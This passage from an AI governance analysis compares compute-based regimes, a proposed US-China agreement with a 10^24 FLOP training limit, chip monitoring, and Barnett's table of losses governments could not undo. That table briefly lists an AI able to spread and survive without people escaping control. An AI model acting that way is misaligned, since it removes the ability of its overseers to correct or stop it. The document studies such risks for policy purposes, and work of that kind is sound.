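American duties on frontier developers apply less widely when capital is scarce. Cheaper chips could bring a developer's spending below the thresholds for the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers, and slow sales could keep its revenue below California's threshold for full duties. The draft Great American AI Act, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), could also prevent California from fixing gaps in its own law for three years. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a separate Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would let the federal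 government block unsafe models. That power would work under any shortage because it applies to the finished model.

The proposed agreement does best on the second question because its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is so strict. An ordinary chip or power cap has no direct effect when something else is scarcer, but almost any company can obtain the 290 H100s and $1.4 million needed to reach this limit. The agreement would therefore restrict frontier developers in all three futures.

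If capital were scarce, it would be harder to see who has chips, because suppliers might sell their surplus to many small buyers. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

The head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar agency, which could lower its limit to offset better methods or raise it if that seemed safe.

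### What governments could not undo

A government that doesn't want such an agreement now might still want to be able to join one later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 ways governments could lose that option and rates how easily they could reverse each one.

| Rating | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Chip owners defeat the monitoring; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspections; states won't enforce the rules |
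| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips spread beyond tracking; new chip production spreads too; developers learn to train across small, scattered clusters; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; the United States and China lose influence or go to war |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep improving; new approaches need far less training compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; its weights get out; an AI that can spread and survive without people gets loose |

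All five losses in the last row concern knowledge or finished models. A government can seize chips, cut off electricity or block a loan, but it can't make researchers forget a method. Chips aren't easy to recover either. Barnett writes that their widespread proliferation "might be effectively irreversible", a more pessimistic assessment than the table gives.

The type of shortage could affect which loss comes first. A chip shortage gives developers a stronger reason to improve their methods but leaves them fewer chips for experiments. A power shortage encourages developers to spread training across many sites. If capital runs short, surplus chips may spread to small buyers, so a government that expects this would benefit from starting a chip register before the surplus appears.

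Barnett's ratings are one researcher's judgement, not independent support for the agreement. Barnett helped write it, works at the same institute as its other authors, and uses a regime based on it to decide what counts as a loss. According to the paper, its measures are less useful to governments that would settle for much lower assurance. For example, California could keep requiring safety reports even if thousands of chips had disappeared.

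The definition of a dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to develop a more dangerous one, either as it is or after modification. On a broad reading, some existing models might already qualify, in which case limiting training would no longer be enough. Barnett thinks governments still have time, but that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

### Where all four fail together

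All four regimes become less effective as developers need less compute to train a given model. A model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²⁴ in a little over six years if methods improve threefold a year, or in about 20 months if they improve 60-fold a year. The model would then be far below the European and American thresholds, and a developer could train it without the large cluster that export controls are meant to deny.

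Officials could keep lowering the agreement's limits, but if the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites had to shrink threefold a year to give the same assurance, they would soon have to inspect the owners of very small clusters.

| Years | Largest unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100-equivalents |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |

After three years, inspectors would have to keep track of individual chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research. They expect that without such restrictions, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

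Existing models are a more immediate problem. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these models have public weights, so the agreement would let people keep using them and limit only further training. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run such a model, and inspectors would not have to visit a cluster of that size.

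Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't be enough to reassure other countries, because developers make many copies during training and no one has found a way to prove to them that every copy is gone. Export controls don't stop anyone from downloading weights, and the European and American duties fall mainly on developers, who can't recall weights once they've been downloaded.

The agreement's focus on training assumes that existing models can't do much to advance AI research by themselves. Scher and colleagues thought this was probably true in August 2025. A year later, Barnett listed the race to automate AI research among the trends that could end governments' ability to restrain AI. If models can find better methods themselves, inspectors will also have to watch how companies use them.

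### The case for and against the agreement

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and cite surveys in which many experts put the risk at around that level. No company or country can remove the danger by stopping alone. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement would remove much of the pressure to race, and people could still use existing AI. Delaying an agreement would make it harder to carry out, because there would be more chips, spread among more owners, and methods would have improved.

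The paper also acknowledges large drawbacks. The world would give up the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. These drawbacks might be worth accepting to avoid a 10% chance of extinction, but only if the agreement greatly reduced that chance. A country that left after ten years would still have its chips and could quickly resume large training runs. Eliminating both the chips and the industry that makes them might delay those runs by a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services that run on those chips.

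The compute limit is hard to defend with evidence. Dozens of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP were in use by mid-2025 without causing a catastrophe. Its proponents reply that nobody can reliably predict what a model will do before training it, and that better methods will make future models trained with the same compute more capable. These are good reasons for caution, but they could justify almost any limit. The proponents also call their own numbers guesses.

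The agreement would also give governments new powers over researchers. The paper proposing it argues that, without a halt, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would threaten freedom more. This will persuade only readers who expect somebody to build superintelligence fairly soon. In the United States, research bans would raise a free-speech question. American law treats some nuclear information as secret even when a private citizen produces it, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether that is constitutional.

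A central weakness in enforcement is that the United States and China could each block a surprise inspection on its own territory, since both would have to consent. Each would still have its intelligence agencies and the routine inspections, which would probably reveal a very large secret data centre but might miss a small research team.

A government that accepts the 10% estimate has a serious case for negotiating such an agreement. One that doesn't can still take several of the steps Barnett recommends, such as tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities. These steps would also help with much milder rules. Barnett's advice to restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips has a bigger drawback, because it would make those buyers depend on the big cloud companies.

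### A checklist for a draft regime

1. Which developers must the rule reach, and would it still reach them if they used a tenth of the compute or chip rents halved?
2. If the rule limits an input, is the limit tighter than what the scarcest input already allows?
3. If it sets conditions on access, where else could a developer get the same input, and at what price?
4. Can officials check a developer's figures against a second input, such as electricity use or a computing contract?
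5. What can officials do about a dangerous model that someone has already trained, copied or released?
6. Who can change the rule, what evidence do they need, how long does it take, and who can block them?
7. Which of the possible losses could no government reverse, and does the rule take effect before they happen?
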